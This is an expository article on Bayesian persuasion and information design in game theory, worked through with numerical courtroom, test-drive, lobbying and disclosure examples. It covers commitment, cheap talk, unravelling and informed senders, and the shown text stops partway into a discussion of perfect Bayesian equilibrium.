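# Bayesian persuasion and neutral disclosure of information in games

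## States, beliefs and disclosure rules

Bayesian persuasion is the study, in game theory and economics, of how one party can change another's decision by choosing what the other will learn. The persuader decides in advance which evidence will be revealed and how precise it will be, and the other party, knowing this, draws the correct conclusions. The persuader offers no money, makes no threats and, in the standard model, cannot lie. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists this alongside two more familiar ways of influencing people: changing their incentives and making an action easier for them. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Many economists call the same subject "information design", most often when several people receive information and each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

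Much information comes from parties who are not trying to persuade anyone. A testing laboratory may not care whether a product sells, a weather forecaster may not care whether anyone carries an umbrella, and a mediator can pass messages between two sides without preferring either side's plan. Their reports still change beliefs by Bayes' rule, just as a persuader's do, and so change actions.

### One judge, one test

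The trial example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant. Whether he is guilty or innocent is the *state*, the unknown fact on which payoffs depend. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting a guilty defendant or acquitting an innocent one, and 0 for either mistake. Her *prior*, the probability of guilt she assigns before seeing any evidence, is 0.3, and everyone else in the model shares it.

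If the judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability p, her expected payoff is p from convicting and 1 − p from acquitting. So she convicts when p is above one half and acquits when it is below. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts, as the prosecutor prefers. At the prior, where the probability of guilt is 30 percent, she acquits and is right 70 percent of the time.

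A laboratory compares a fibre from the scene with the defendant's coat. If he is guilty, it reports a match with probability 0.7; if he is innocent, with probability 0.1 (both numbers are invented). Otherwise it reports no match. The *signal* is the single result that reaches the judge. The *disclosure rule* gives the probability of each signal in each state. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the whole rule a signal, and Kamenica lists "experiment", "information structure" and "data-generating process" among the other names for the rule.

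The judge sees the result and also knows the rule. She needs both, since a match means nothing from a laboratory that reports matches for everyone. Bayes' rule combines them into her *posterior*, the probability she gives to guilt after seeing the signal. She multiplies the prior probability of guilt by the probability of a match when the defendant is guilty, and divides by the total probability of a match:

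Pr(guilty | match) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75

The same step after no match gives 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125. Counting 1,000 such defendants leads to the same figures.

| | Match | No match | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Innocent | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| All | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Share guilty | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3 |

The judge convicts after a match and acquits otherwise. Her verdict is right in 840 cases out of 1,000, up from 700.

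A match comes up 28 percent of the time and no match 72 percent, so the average posterior is 0.28 × 0.75 + 0.72 × 0.125 = 0.3, the same as the prior. This would hold with other numbers too, because weighting each posterior by the frequency of its signal adds up the guilty defendants in the two groups, here 210 + 90 = 300 out of 1,000. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors *Bayes plausible* when its average equals the prior.

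Bayes plausibility limits every provider of information. No laboratory can leave the judge's belief at 0.75 after every trial, or raise her average belief above the prior of 0.3. Evidence that sometimes raises her belief must sometimes lower it. This is the only limit, since Kamenica and Gentzkow show that every Bayes-plausible distribution of posteriors has a disclosure rule that produces it. In each state, the rule sends the signal for a given posterior with a probability equal to the posterior probability of that state times the frequency of that posterior, divided by the state's prior. For a match when the defendant is guilty, this gives 0.75 × 0.28 / 0.3 = 0.7, the laboratory's original probability. Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, notes that specialists in repeated games call this result the "splitting lemma".

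No disclosure rule can change the judge's average belief, but different rules can lead to quite different verdicts. With no test the judge never convicts, with the fibre test she convicts 28 percent of defendants, and with a perfect test she convicts 30 percent. A less accurate laboratory, which matches 70 percent of the guilty but also 45 percent of the innocent, raises her belief in guilt only to 0.21 / 0.525 = 0.4 after a match, so she acquits everybody, as she would with no test. Its reports are informative, but they never move her belief past one half, the threshold at which her verdict changes. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who wants a conviction whatever the truth, designs his investigation around that threshold.

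Kamenica and Gentzkow's model still applies when no test can reveal the whole truth. They redefine the state as the result of the most informative test that anyone could run, so every feasible test is a noisy version of that result. The judge's payoff from convicting becomes the probability that the conviction is just, given that result, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

### When several people act

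A judge deciding alone can choose her best action once she has her posterior. When people's payoffs depend on one another's actions, they are in a game, and each must also form a view of what the others will do. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) divides such a situation into a basic game and an information structure. The basic game consists of the players, their available actions, their payoffs in each state and the common prior. The information structure consists of what each player may learn, with the probabilities of this in each state. A provider of information changes the information structure but not the basic game.

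A player's *type* is her private information, and her plan specifies an action for each type she might have. The players' plans form a *Bayesian equilibrium* if no player, whatever her type, can expect to do better by choosing a different action, given her beliefs about the others' types and their plans.

Suppose a second judge joins the first. Each gives her own verdict on the same defendant and gets 1 for a just verdict, as before, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the two verdicts agree. If the laboratory reads out its result in open court, the result is a *public signal*, one that all players see in common. After a match, each judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.75 and knows that her colleague does too. If both convict, each expects 0.75 + 0.2 = 0.95, against 0.25 for acquitting alone, so neither gains by switching.

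The laboratory might instead run two separate fibre tests and show each judge the result of only one. The results are then *private signals*, because each judge sees only her own. A judge who finds a match still puts guilt at 0.75, but she must also estimate what her colleague has seen. The colleague has a match with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55. Suppose both judges plan to convict on a match and acquit otherwise. After a match, convicting earns 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.86 and acquitting earns 0.34. After no match, acquitting earns 1.04 and convicting earns 0.16, so the plans form a Bayesian equilibrium. The judges then reach different verdicts in about a quarter of trials, which never happens when they act on a result read out in court.

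A game can have more than one equilibrium under the same disclosure rule. If the bonus rises to 0.6 and the result is public again, both judges convicting after a match is still an equilibrium, but so is both acquitting, because a judge who expects her colleague to acquit gets 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85 by acquitting too and 0.75 by convicting alone. For most of their survey, Bergemann and Morris assume that the provider can choose which equilibrium the players reach. They treat the pessimistic case, where the players settle on the equilibrium the provider likes least, separately.

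### Telling providers apart

A disclosure rule is a table of probabilities, and a prosecutor's office and a laboratory with no interest in the case could use the same table. Telling them apart requires knowing what the provider wants, what it knows when it chooses the rule, whether it must follow the rule afterwards, and whether it can check the facts itself.

The prosecutor gets a payoff of 1 from a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He is a *sender*, a party who chooses the disclosure rule because it cares about the resulting actions. The judge, who sees the signal and acts, is the *receiver*. Kamenica allows the sender to be a social planner who wants the best outcome for everyone, since such a planner still cares what people do. A *neutral provider* is one whose payoff does not depend on the actions. Its payoff gives it no reason to prefer one rule over another, so something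 else, perhaps a professional standard or a client's instructions, has to decide which rule it uses. "Neutral" also has other senses, and a provider can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

In the standard model, the sender picks a rule and the receiver sees which one. Chance then draws the state and the signal, and the receiver sees the signal and acts. A party that picks its rule before learning the state does so *ex ante*, while one that already knows the state does so at the *interim* stage. The difference matters because an informed party's choice of rule can itself be evidence about the state. If a prosecutor who knew the truth asked for the sloppy fibre test when the better one was available, the judge would have reason to wonder why. A rule can depend on the state even if the party that picks it does not know the state. Bergemann and Morris observe that a doctor can order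 a diagnostic test without knowing the patient's condition, and a prosecutor may never find out whether the defendant did it.

*Commitment* means that the provider must report according to the announced rule, whatever the signal. The judge's figure of 0.75 depends on it. Suppose the laboratory announces the fibre test and then reports half of its non-matches as matches. Out of 1,000 defendants, 255 guilty and 385 innocent ones are now reported as matches, so the chance of guilt after a reported match is about 0.4. A judge who trusts the announcement will convict people she ought to acquit, and one who realises that the laboratory is misreporting will stop convicting anybody. Without commitment or any means of checking, the provider's messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they are costless, unverifiable and non-binding. Forges distinguishes persuasion from cheap talk by whether lying is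 possible, since a persuader controls what others see but cannot misreport it.

A laboratory can test a fibre directly, but a mediator in a pay dispute may know only what the employer and the union choose to tell her about their finances, and both have reasons to distort it. Bergemann and Morris call a designer "omniscient" if its signals can depend on the state and on everything the players privately know. Other designers must ask the players for their private information or do without it. If they ask, they must also make it in the players' interest to answer truthfully, a condition the laboratory does not face.

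### Where the two lines of work began

The theory of how an interested party reveals information goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler's work on repeated games, in reports of 1966 to 1968 for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to Kamenica, the worry was that American conduct in a series of arms talks might reveal the nature of the American arsenal. In their model, two players repeat one of two zero-sum games forever. Only one player knows which game it is, and the other watches that player's moves for clues. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) used much the same mathematics but made the disclosure rule an explicit choice, which Kamenica thinks helped set off the wave of applied research that followed. But Forges notes that Aumann and Maschler's informed player knows the state and cannot commit, while the sender in Bayesian persuasion chooses a reliable experiment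 before knowing the state.

The theory of impartial devices that send signals to players begins with Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974), which lets players base their actions on random events that do not affect the payoffs and that each player may observe only in part. The paper has no explicit mediator, as Forges and Ray note in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’* (2024), but someone who drew lots and whispered an instruction to each player would serve the same purpose. Myerson's *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems* (1982) added private information by having players report what they know to a central party, who then recommends an action to each. This party is a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who maximizes his own payoff and so is not impartial, as Forges, Koessler and Salamanca note in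 *Interacting mechanisms* (2024). The framework nevertheless led to communication equilibrium, in which a *mediator* collects reports and sends back messages by a fixed rule. Forges's *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium* (1986) and Myerson's *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986) gave that idea its general form.

Bergemann and Morris treat the two lines of research as special cases of one problem. The problem reduces to Bayesian persuasion when there is a single player and the designer can draw on information the player lacks, and to communication through a mediator when there are many players and the designer has no information beyond theirs.

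## How a sender with a stake chooses what to reveal

The prosecutor gains from every conviction, and the judge knows it. He cannot misreport a result and she reasons correctly, so he controls only which evidence she will see. Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether he can benefit from that control and, if so, which investigation he should order.

### The game, move by move

In the general model each player's payoff may depend both on the receiver's action and on the state. Kamenica sets out the play in six steps:

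1. The sender chooses a disclosure rule. Every rule is open to him and none costs more than another.
2. The receiver sees which rule he chose.
3. Chance draws the state from the prior.
4. Chance draws a signal, using the probabilities that the rule gives for that state.
5. The receiver sees the signal and forms her posterior.
6. She takes the action that gives her the highest expected payoff at that posterior.

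At step 1 both players know only the prior, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from the sender's choice of rule. After step 5 they again hold the same belief, the posterior that follows from the signal.

The receiver also does not have to guess at the sender's motives, because the rule fixes what each signal means. Cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, expecting this, sends uninformative ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow's game does not, because the sender must follow the rule, which carries information whatever the players expect.

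### The prosecutor's best investigation

The prosecutor's best rule uses two signals, which Kamenica and Gentzkow label "guilty" and "innocent". If the defendant is guilty, the investigation always yields "guilty". If he is innocent, it yields "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7.

Out of 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. All of them get the signal "guilty", and so do 300 of the 700 innocent defendants. Half the defendants with that signal are guilty, so the judge's posterior is 0.5 and she convicts. The other 400 defendants get the signal "innocent", so her posterior for them is 0 and she acquits. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

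| Disclosure rule | Posteriors | Convictions per 1,000 | Correct verdicts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.3 | 0 | 700 |
| Fibre test | 0.125 and 0.75 | 280 | 840 |
| Perfect test | 0 and 1 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Prosecutor's rule | 0 and 0.5 | 600 | 700 |

The prosecutor can get at most 600 convictions. The judge convicts a group only if at least half of its members are guilty. Only 300 defendants are guilty, so the group can include at most 300 innocent ones. If he added one more, she would acquit the whole group.

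As the last column of the table shows, only the prosecutor benefits from the test. His expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.6, while the judge's stays at 0.7. Under his rule she decides 700 cases correctly, convicting 300 guilty defendants and acquitting 400 innocent ones, and she would also get 700 right with no test by acquitting everyone. The signal "innocent" doesn't change her decision, and after "guilty" she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so neither signal is worth anything to her. Her errors change from acquitting 300 guilty people to convicting 300 innocent ones, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's example assumes that she minds the two equally.

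The judge cannot be worse off than with no test, whatever rule the prosecutor picks, because she could always ignore the signal and acquit. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) extends this guarantee to a receiver who acts on a biased version of the correct posterior. Kamenica and Gentzkow infer from the original guarantee that if persuasion systematically harms the people it is aimed at, those people are probably not fully rational.

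The rule relies on the judge convicting when she is indifferent, but this matters little in the example. If she acquitted when indifferent, the prosecutor could put 299 innocent defendants in the "guilty" group instead of 300, and she would strictly prefer to convict. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) shows that this kind of adjustment usually works. In a finite model, the sender gets the same payoff in every equilibrium if each action that is ever best for the receiver is her only best action at some belief.

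They also give a trial in which it fails. The judge can now punish a convicted defendant with life imprisonment or death, and regards the two as equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from an execution. With a prior of 0.25, the best rule again produces posteriors of 0 and 0.5. His expected payoff is 0.5 if the judge breaks ties his way. If she breaks them against him, it is −0.5, and he would rather reveal nothing. More evidence can't help him, because she is indifferent between the two punishments at every belief.

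### From rules to posteriors to a picture

Counting defendants works when there are two states and two actions. In general, searching through all disclosure rules is awkward because changing the rule affects both how often each signal appears and how the receiver responds to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this difficulty in two steps.

The receiver's posterior after a signal determines her action. It also gives the probability of each state, which matters if the sender's payoff depends on the state. The sender's expected payoff after the signal is therefore a function of her posterior alone, called the *value function*.

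The other step uses Bayes plausibility. Since that is the only limit on posteriors, the sender can search directly for the Bayes-plausible spread that gives the value function its highest average, without considering rules. He then recovers the rule from the formula in the previous section. For example, the probability of the signal "guilty" when the defendant is innocent is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7.

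The sender never needs more signals than the receiver has actions. If two signals lead her to the same action, he can merge them into one, and she will still want to take that action. He can therefore phrase each signal as a recommendation, such as "convict" or "acquit." Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that he never needs more signals than there are states.

With two states, the problem can be drawn as a graph, with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's expected payoff on the vertical axis. The prosecutor's value function is 0 when the probability is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or higher.

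A rule with two signals corresponds to two points on this graph. The prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at the prior of 0.3, of the straight line joining them, because the signal frequencies that average the two posteriors to 0.3 also average the two payoffs. For the fibre test, the line runs from height 0 at 0.125 to height 1 at 0.75, so the expected payoff is 0.28. For the perfect test, the line joins the two ends of the graph and the expected payoff is 0.3. Moving either point left raises the line at the prior, as long as the right point stays at height 1. The best rule therefore puts the left point at 0 and the right point at 0.5, which gives an expected payoff of 0.6.

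Repeating the exercise for every possible prior traces out the *concavification* of the value function, the smallest concave function that lies on or above it. In this example, the concavification rises in a straight line from 0 to a height of 1 at a probability of 0.5, then stays flat. Its height at the prior is the most a committed sender can get, and he gains from persuasion exactly when that height is above the value function there. With a prior of 0.4, the prosecutor could get convictions 80 percent of the time. With a prior of 0.5 or more, the judge convicts without any evidence, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain.

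*The Persuasion Duality* (Dworczak and Kolotilin, 2019) gives a second way to find the answer and check it. It starts from any straight line that lies on or above the value function everywhere. The line's height at the prior is an upper bound on the sender's expected payoff, because the average height of a straight line is the same for every Bayes-plausible spread. The best rule attains the lowest such bound. For the prosecutor, this bound comes from the line with height 0 at certain innocence and 2 at certain guilt. The paper interprets these two heights as prices of the states. An innocent defendant is worth nothing to the prosecutor, and a guilty one is worth two convictions, his own and that of an innocent defendant who can be convicted along with him. At the prior, where the probability of guilt is 0.3, the line's height is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

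The graphical method is not usable with more than three states. Dworczak and Kolotilin note that concavification is not always tractable, and Kamenica reports a result from computer science that finding the sender's best payoff is computationally very hard in general.

### When the sender gains, and when he reveals everything

One can often tell without drawing anything whether the sender will benefit from persuasion. Kamenica and Gentzkow's test has two conditions. The first is that there is *information the sender would share*, meaning some belief that, if he privately held it, he would rather pass on than have the receiver act on the prior. The second is that the receiver's best action at the prior beats her other actions by a clear margin. The sender can gain if both conditions hold and cannot gain if the first fails. When the receiver has finitely many actions, the second condition fails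 only at priors that leave her exactly indifferent between her best actions.

The trial example easily meets the conditions for the sender to gain from disclosure. The prosecutor would share evidence of guilt, and at the prior the judge's expected payoff is 0.7 from acquitting and 0.3 from convicting. Because of that margin, news that slightly lowers her belief in guilt doesn't change her decision. Suppose he picks a rule that usually lowers that belief from 0.3 to 0.28 and occasionally raises it to 0.9. She still acquits at 0.28, but about 3 percent of the time her belief rises to 0.9 and she convicts. This rule is much worse for him than his best one, but better than revealing nothing.

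The argument requires a receiver whose action does not change when her belief changes slightly. If she can adjust her action continuously, bad news always hurts the sender at least a little, and the result does not apply. Kamenica and Gentzkow also caution that the sender's gain may become arbitrarily small as a finite set of actions grows large.

When the receiver's action is continuous, how much the sender reveals depends on the shape of his value function. If it is concave, spreading out the receiver's beliefs lowers its average, so he reveals nothing. If it is convex, spreading them out raises the average, so he reveals everything. For example, a judge in a civil case might set a fine between 0 and 1 equal to her probability of guilt, which starts at 0.3. If the plaintiff, who is the sender, cares more about getting some fine than about getting a large one, his payoff might be the square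 root of the fine, which is concave in her belief. His expected payoff is then about 0.55 if he reveals nothing and 0.3 if he reveals everything. If his payoff is the square of the fine, he expects 0.09 if he reveals nothing and still 0.3 if he reveals everything. If it is the fine itself, he expects 0.3 under every disclosure rule.

Full disclosure can be optimal for the sender even when the value function is not convex. Dworczak and Kolotilin derive the exact condition. With two states, the straight line joining the two ends of the value function must never pass below the function. In the criminal trial, this line has a height of only 0.5 at the belief where the prosecutor's payoff jumps to 1, so a perfect test cannot be his best choice.

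### Two marks of an optimal rule

Two features of the prosecutor's rule hold much more widely. First, when the judge acquits, which is the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain the defendant is innocent. If the acquitted group included any guilty defendants, he could move them to the other group, which would add convictions and strengthen the case for convicting everyone there. Second, the evidence behind a conviction is only just sufficient: it leaves her posterior at the threshold, where both verdicts are worth the same to her. If her posterior were any higher, he could add some innocent defendants to the group without losing the convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove a version of each for any finite number of states, the second under a mild condition that rules out certain ties in the sender's preferences.

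The second feature, the judge's indifference, is less robust than the first. It need not hold if she has private information or can investigate a little herself after the signal, because the prosecutor then no longer knows exactly where her threshold lies.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find both marks in a seller's free trial. A customer will buy a car only if she expects it to suit her at least as well as her alternative. Suppose the match between customer and car is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the alternative is worth 0.6 (again, invented numbers). The average match is 0.5, so without more information she does not buy. The test drive that sells the most cars reveals only whether the match is below 0.2. One fifth of customers learn that it is, and they know the car is not for them. The other four fifths have an average match of exactly 0.6, and they buy. A test drive that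 revealed everything would sell to only 40 percent of customers, but it would leave customers better off on average, whereas under the dealer's rule their average gain over the alternative is zero.

In the same example, concavifying the dealer's payoff as a function of the average match overstates what the dealer can achieve, even though the customer cares only about that average. It gives sales of 83 percent, which no test drive can reach, because the customers who walk away would need an average match of 0 and hardly any customer has a match that low. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this method determines whether the dealer can gain, but gives only an upper bound on how much.

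An outsider can also use the theory to test whether the evidence someone received looks like the work of a persuader. Mensch (2026), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, considers an analyst who sees how often the receiver takes each action in each state and knows the receiver's payoffs but not the sender's. If the sender gains from persuasion, leaving the receiver at the prior must be strictly worse for him than what he did. So no rearrangement of the posteriors should keep every action exactly as frequent in every state while sometimes leaving her at the prior.

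The fibre test fails this check. When the judge acquits after the test, the judge's probability of guilt is 0.125, but a mixture of posteriors at 0 and at 0.3, the prior, could have produced the same acquittals. No sender who gained from persuasion and could choose any rule would have picked the fibre test, whatever he wanted from the trial. The prosecutor's rule passes, and so does the perfect test, which a sender who wanted correct verdicts would choose. The sender must be free to choose any rule for the check to apply, because an interested party with only one imperfect test available would also fail it. Mensch describes empirical work outside the laboratory as quite sparse.

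### Closer preferences, less information

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender whose interests are closer to the receiver's may reveal either more or less information.

If the judge instead minds freeing a guilty defendant one and a half times as much as convicting an innocent one, she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.4, so her preferences are closer to the prosecutor's. His best rule now produces posteriors of 0 and 0.4, and he gets convictions 75 percent of the time. He does better, but she learns less, because the signal "guilty" now covers 450 innocent people in every 1,000 defendants instead of 300. If her threshold is 0.3, she convicts everybody at the prior, so the prosecutor gets his highest possible payoff and has no reason to investigate.

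Their lobbying example goes the other way. A politician sets a policy between 0 and 1 and wants it to match the state ω, the best policy for society, so she chooses the expected value of ω. A lobbyist wants the policy αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed position above 1 that his employers favour, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how far his wishes follow the public interest. Each loses the square of the distance between the policy and the one they want. Expanding the lobbyist's loss and dropping the terms whose average is the same under every rule leaves

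(2α − 1) × (expected state)²

The lobbyist's preferences are closer to the politician's when α is higher. When α is above one half, the lobbyist's expected payoff is convex in the politician's belief, and he commissions a study that reveals everything. When α is below one half, the payoff is concave and he commissions no study. Closer preferences therefore lead to more disclosure, with a jump from none to full at one half. The employers' position, ω\*, does not affect how much he discloses, because the expected loss it causes him is the same whatever study he commissions. A lobbyist with extreme employers discloses as much as one with moderate employers and the same α.

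In the example, the lobbyist never chooses a slanted study, but industry-funded research often seems to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow take this as a sign that in such cases the audience is not fully rational, the lobbyist can distort the results afterwards, or the real payoffs differ from the simple ones in the example.

Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, study what makes a sender reveal more, which they call an open question outside a few special cases. With two states, the sender reveals more, whatever the prior, exactly when his value function becomes "coarsely more convex". Roughly, this means that wherever splitting a belief in two never hurt him before the change, it still doesn't, and wherever it strictly helped, it still does. With more than two states, the conclusion holds for every prior only if the value function also has a particular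 shape. They apply this to quality ratings and find that, under some conditions on producers' costs, a regulator who wants to help consumers should make ratings more informative when quality becomes more expensive to produce. They also show that no change in the prior leads every sender to reveal more.

### The case for assuming commitment

The analysis so far assumes that the prosecutor reports "innocent" when that is the investigation's result, although he would rather not. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this is a strong assumption but argue that it often holds closely enough.

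Sometimes the law commits the sender to a rule for disclosing information. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) the United States Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. He will volunteer the evidence against the accused himself, so all the material evidence is disclosed. In medicine, the major journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone, and the US Food and Drug Administration requires the design of a drug trial in advance. Sometimes the receiver watches the test herself, as with a public taste test for a soft drink or a trial version of a program. Organisations also commit themselves, as when a university department follows fixed rules about what it will ask for in a tenure review.

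Bayesian persuasion applies less obviously to a school's grading policy, because the school may know each pupil's ability before it gives the grade. Kamenica explains that it still applies as long as there are many pupils and the policy is public. Employers then know the spread of abilities and what each grade means, so the school is in the same position as a prosecutor with a thousand defendants.

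Kamenica also applies the model to speed traps, following Lazear. Suppose 20 patrol cars cover 100 miles of road, one mile each, and the fine is 2.5 times a driver's gain from speeding for a mile, so drivers obey the limit only where the chance of a patrol is at least 0.4. If the police choose the miles at random every day, the chance is 0.2 everywhere and drivers speed everywhere. If the police always use the same 20 miles, drivers obey on those and speed on the other 80. If the police patrol 20 random miles each day within a known 50-mile stretch, the chance there is 0.4 and drivers obey on all 50. This requires that drivers know the pattern and that the police have a reputation for sticking to it.

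Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under an optimal rule the prosecutor never wants to order another test, even after a result of "innocent". If more information at some posterior would raise his expected payoff, he could have built it into the original rule, which would then not have been optimal. In the trial, there is nothing left to learn at a posterior of 0, and at 0.5 he already has his conviction. The rule does not cover evidence outside his control. If an unexpected witness comes forward to clear the defendant, *Brady* requires him to report it.

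Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same as under full commitment even if the sender may keep results to himself, provided that everyone knows which rule he chose and that whatever he says is verifiable. This holds at least when the receiver has a single best action at every belief. Suppose the sender has chosen an optimal rule and that hiding some of its results raised his average payoff. The receiver, who understands what the sender is doing, would end up with some Bayes-plausible spread of posteriors. The sender could have chosen a rule that produced that spread directly, so the first rule was not optimal. Hiding results therefore cannot raise his average payoff. Since he hides a result only when that does not hurt him, it cannot help him after any single result either.

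*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) goes further by splitting the commitment assumption into three parts: the receiver knows which experiments the sender ran, she sees all the results, and the sender cannot fake any. The paper keeps only the last. In its model, the sender runs a number of experiments that the receiver does not observe and shows her whichever results he likes.

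In one example, a product is good or bad with equal probability, and a buyer adopts it only if she thinks it is good with probability at least 3/4. A seller with full commitment would choose a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Suppose instead that he tests in private and, after each test, has an even chance of being able to run another. He then uses a stricter test, which still passes every good product but passes a bad one only one time in five. He runs it as often as he can and shows a pass if he gets one, so a bad product ends up with a pass one time in three. The buyer knows he may have tried repeatedly, so a pass raises her belief that the product is good to exactly 3/4, and she adopts it.

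Arieli and Stewart prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the sender can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has a punishing action, meaning one the sender never prefers to the actions the receiver takes under the committed rule. The second condition holds for a prosecutor who always prefers conviction, since the judge can acquit. Their proof leaves open whether players would settle on this equilibrium, and they cite work by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei in which a stricter notion of equilibrium can prevent the sender from getting the committed payoff.

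The commitment model gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff even when he can fake results. Take an equilibrium of any game in which he privately learns something about the state and then sends a message, whether messages are free, costly, verifiable or costly to falsify. Kamenica and Gentzkow group together all the messages that lead the receiver to the same action and replace each group with an honest recommendation to take that action. The receiver was willing to take the action after every message in the group, so she is willing to take it after the recommendation, and she takes each action as often in each state as before. A committed sender can therefore match the payoff from any such equilibrium.

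Kamenica and Lin (2024) state in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, for any prior and any preferences, the sender does at least as well with commitment as with cheap talk. If the prosecutor in the trial could freely say anything, he would send whichever message got convictions regardless of the evidence. The judge would therefore ignore him, and his conviction rate would fall from 60 percent to zero.

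## When the sender already knows the state

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, the prosecutor chooses his investigation before anyone knows whether the defendant is guilty. Many senders already have some information about the state when they choose. A drug company that registers a trial may already hold private data on how well the drug works, as the Paris School of Economics (2021) notes in a research summary. Registration binds the company to the trial it picks, but the company can still use its data to decide which trial to register.

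An uninformed prosecutor wants the rule that does best on average over guilty and innocent defendants. A prosecutor who knows whether the defendant is guilty may prefer one rule for a guilty defendant and another for an innocent one. An informed prosecutor's choice of rule is also evidence about the case. He is the guilty type if he knows the defendant is guilty, and the innocent type if he knows the defendant is innocent.

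### Unravelling

Grossman and Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied a party who knows a fact and can prove it or stay silent, but cannot fake it. Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely, and the buyer pays whatever quality she expects. The seller knows the quality and can prove it with a free certificate. If no seller showed one, every product would sell for 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs. Once they do, a missing certificate means a quality of 1, 2 or 3, and the price without one drops to 2. Sellers with quality 3 now show theirs, the price drops to 1.5, and sellers with quality 2 follow. In the end the buyer takes silence to mean the worst quality.

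Economists call this *unravelling*. The truth comes out even when the seller would have preferred, before learning the quality, to commit to silence. In the earlier civil case, the plaintiff whose payoff was the square root of the fine did best by revealing nothing, which gave him about 0.55. If he already knows the truth and can prove it, he proves guilt whenever he can, since that brings the full fine. The judge then infers innocence from silence, and the plaintiff's average payoff falls to 0.3.

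The argument works only if the sender always gains when the receiver's belief moves in one direction. A customer facing a monopolist may prefer not to prove how much she wants the product, because the price might go up. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) study senders who disclose evidence to a receiver who then proposes terms, as in monopoly pricing, bargaining over policies and insurance. They find that any combination of payoffs an information designer could achieve also arises in some equilibrium with voluntary disclosure.

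### An informed prosecutor

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the sender chooses which facts to show. In Koessler and Skreta's *Informed Information Design* (2022), an informed sender can choose any disclosure rule, including one that produces a match for some innocent defendants. The game follows the six steps of Bayesian persuasion, except that chance draws the state first and the sender learns it before choosing his rule. He must still report whatever signal the rule produces.

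They rework the trial with different numbers. The prior probability of guilt is 1/6. The judge acquits if the probability of guilt is below 1/3 and otherwise imposes two decades in prison. The prosecutor's payoff is the number of decades imposed. Out of 600 defendants, 100 are guilty, and the rule that is best for the prosecutor before he learns the state groups them with 200 innocent ones. The probability of guilt in the group is then 1/3, so the judge convicts all 300. The prosecutor gets 2 if the defendant is guilty. If the defendant is innocent, he gets 0.8 on average, since 200 of the 500 innocent defendants are in the group. His overall average is 1.

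The prosecutor still chooses this rule when he knows the truth. If he knows the defendant is guilty, the rule already gives him 2, the highest payoff from any verdict. If he knows the defendant is innocent, he would prefer a rule that convicts more innocent people, but a judge who sees an unexpected rule can infer that only a prosecutor with an innocent defendant could gain from it, so she acquits.

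Koessler and Skreta then add a harsher sentence of three decades, which gives the prosecutor a payoff of 3. The judge chooses it when the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. The ex ante best rule stays the same, because 300 sentences of two decades add up to more than the 150 sentences of three decades he could get instead. But the guilty type is no longer satisfied with 2, since a perfect test would get him 3.

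| Rule, with three verdicts | Posteriors | Payoff if guilty | Payoff if innocent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect test | 0 and 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ex ante best rule | 0 and 1/3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Best rule that survives | 0 and 2/3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |

Any rule that survives must give the guilty type a payoff of 3, so every guilty defendant must get three decades. The judge will impose that sentence on a group only if at least two thirds of its members are guilty, so the prosecutor can add at most 50 innocent defendants to the 100 guilty ones, as he does in the last row. His average payoff falls from 1 to 0.75 because he cannot commit to a rule before he learns the truth.

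### What the judge makes of a surprise

"Survives" needs a definition here because the usual one, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, gives a different answer. In such an equilibrium, every player's plan is best given her beliefs, and beliefs follow Bayes' rule after any event that has positive probability under the plans. If the sender picks a rule that nobody expected, Bayes' rule does not apply, and the definition allows the judge to hold almost any belief about him.

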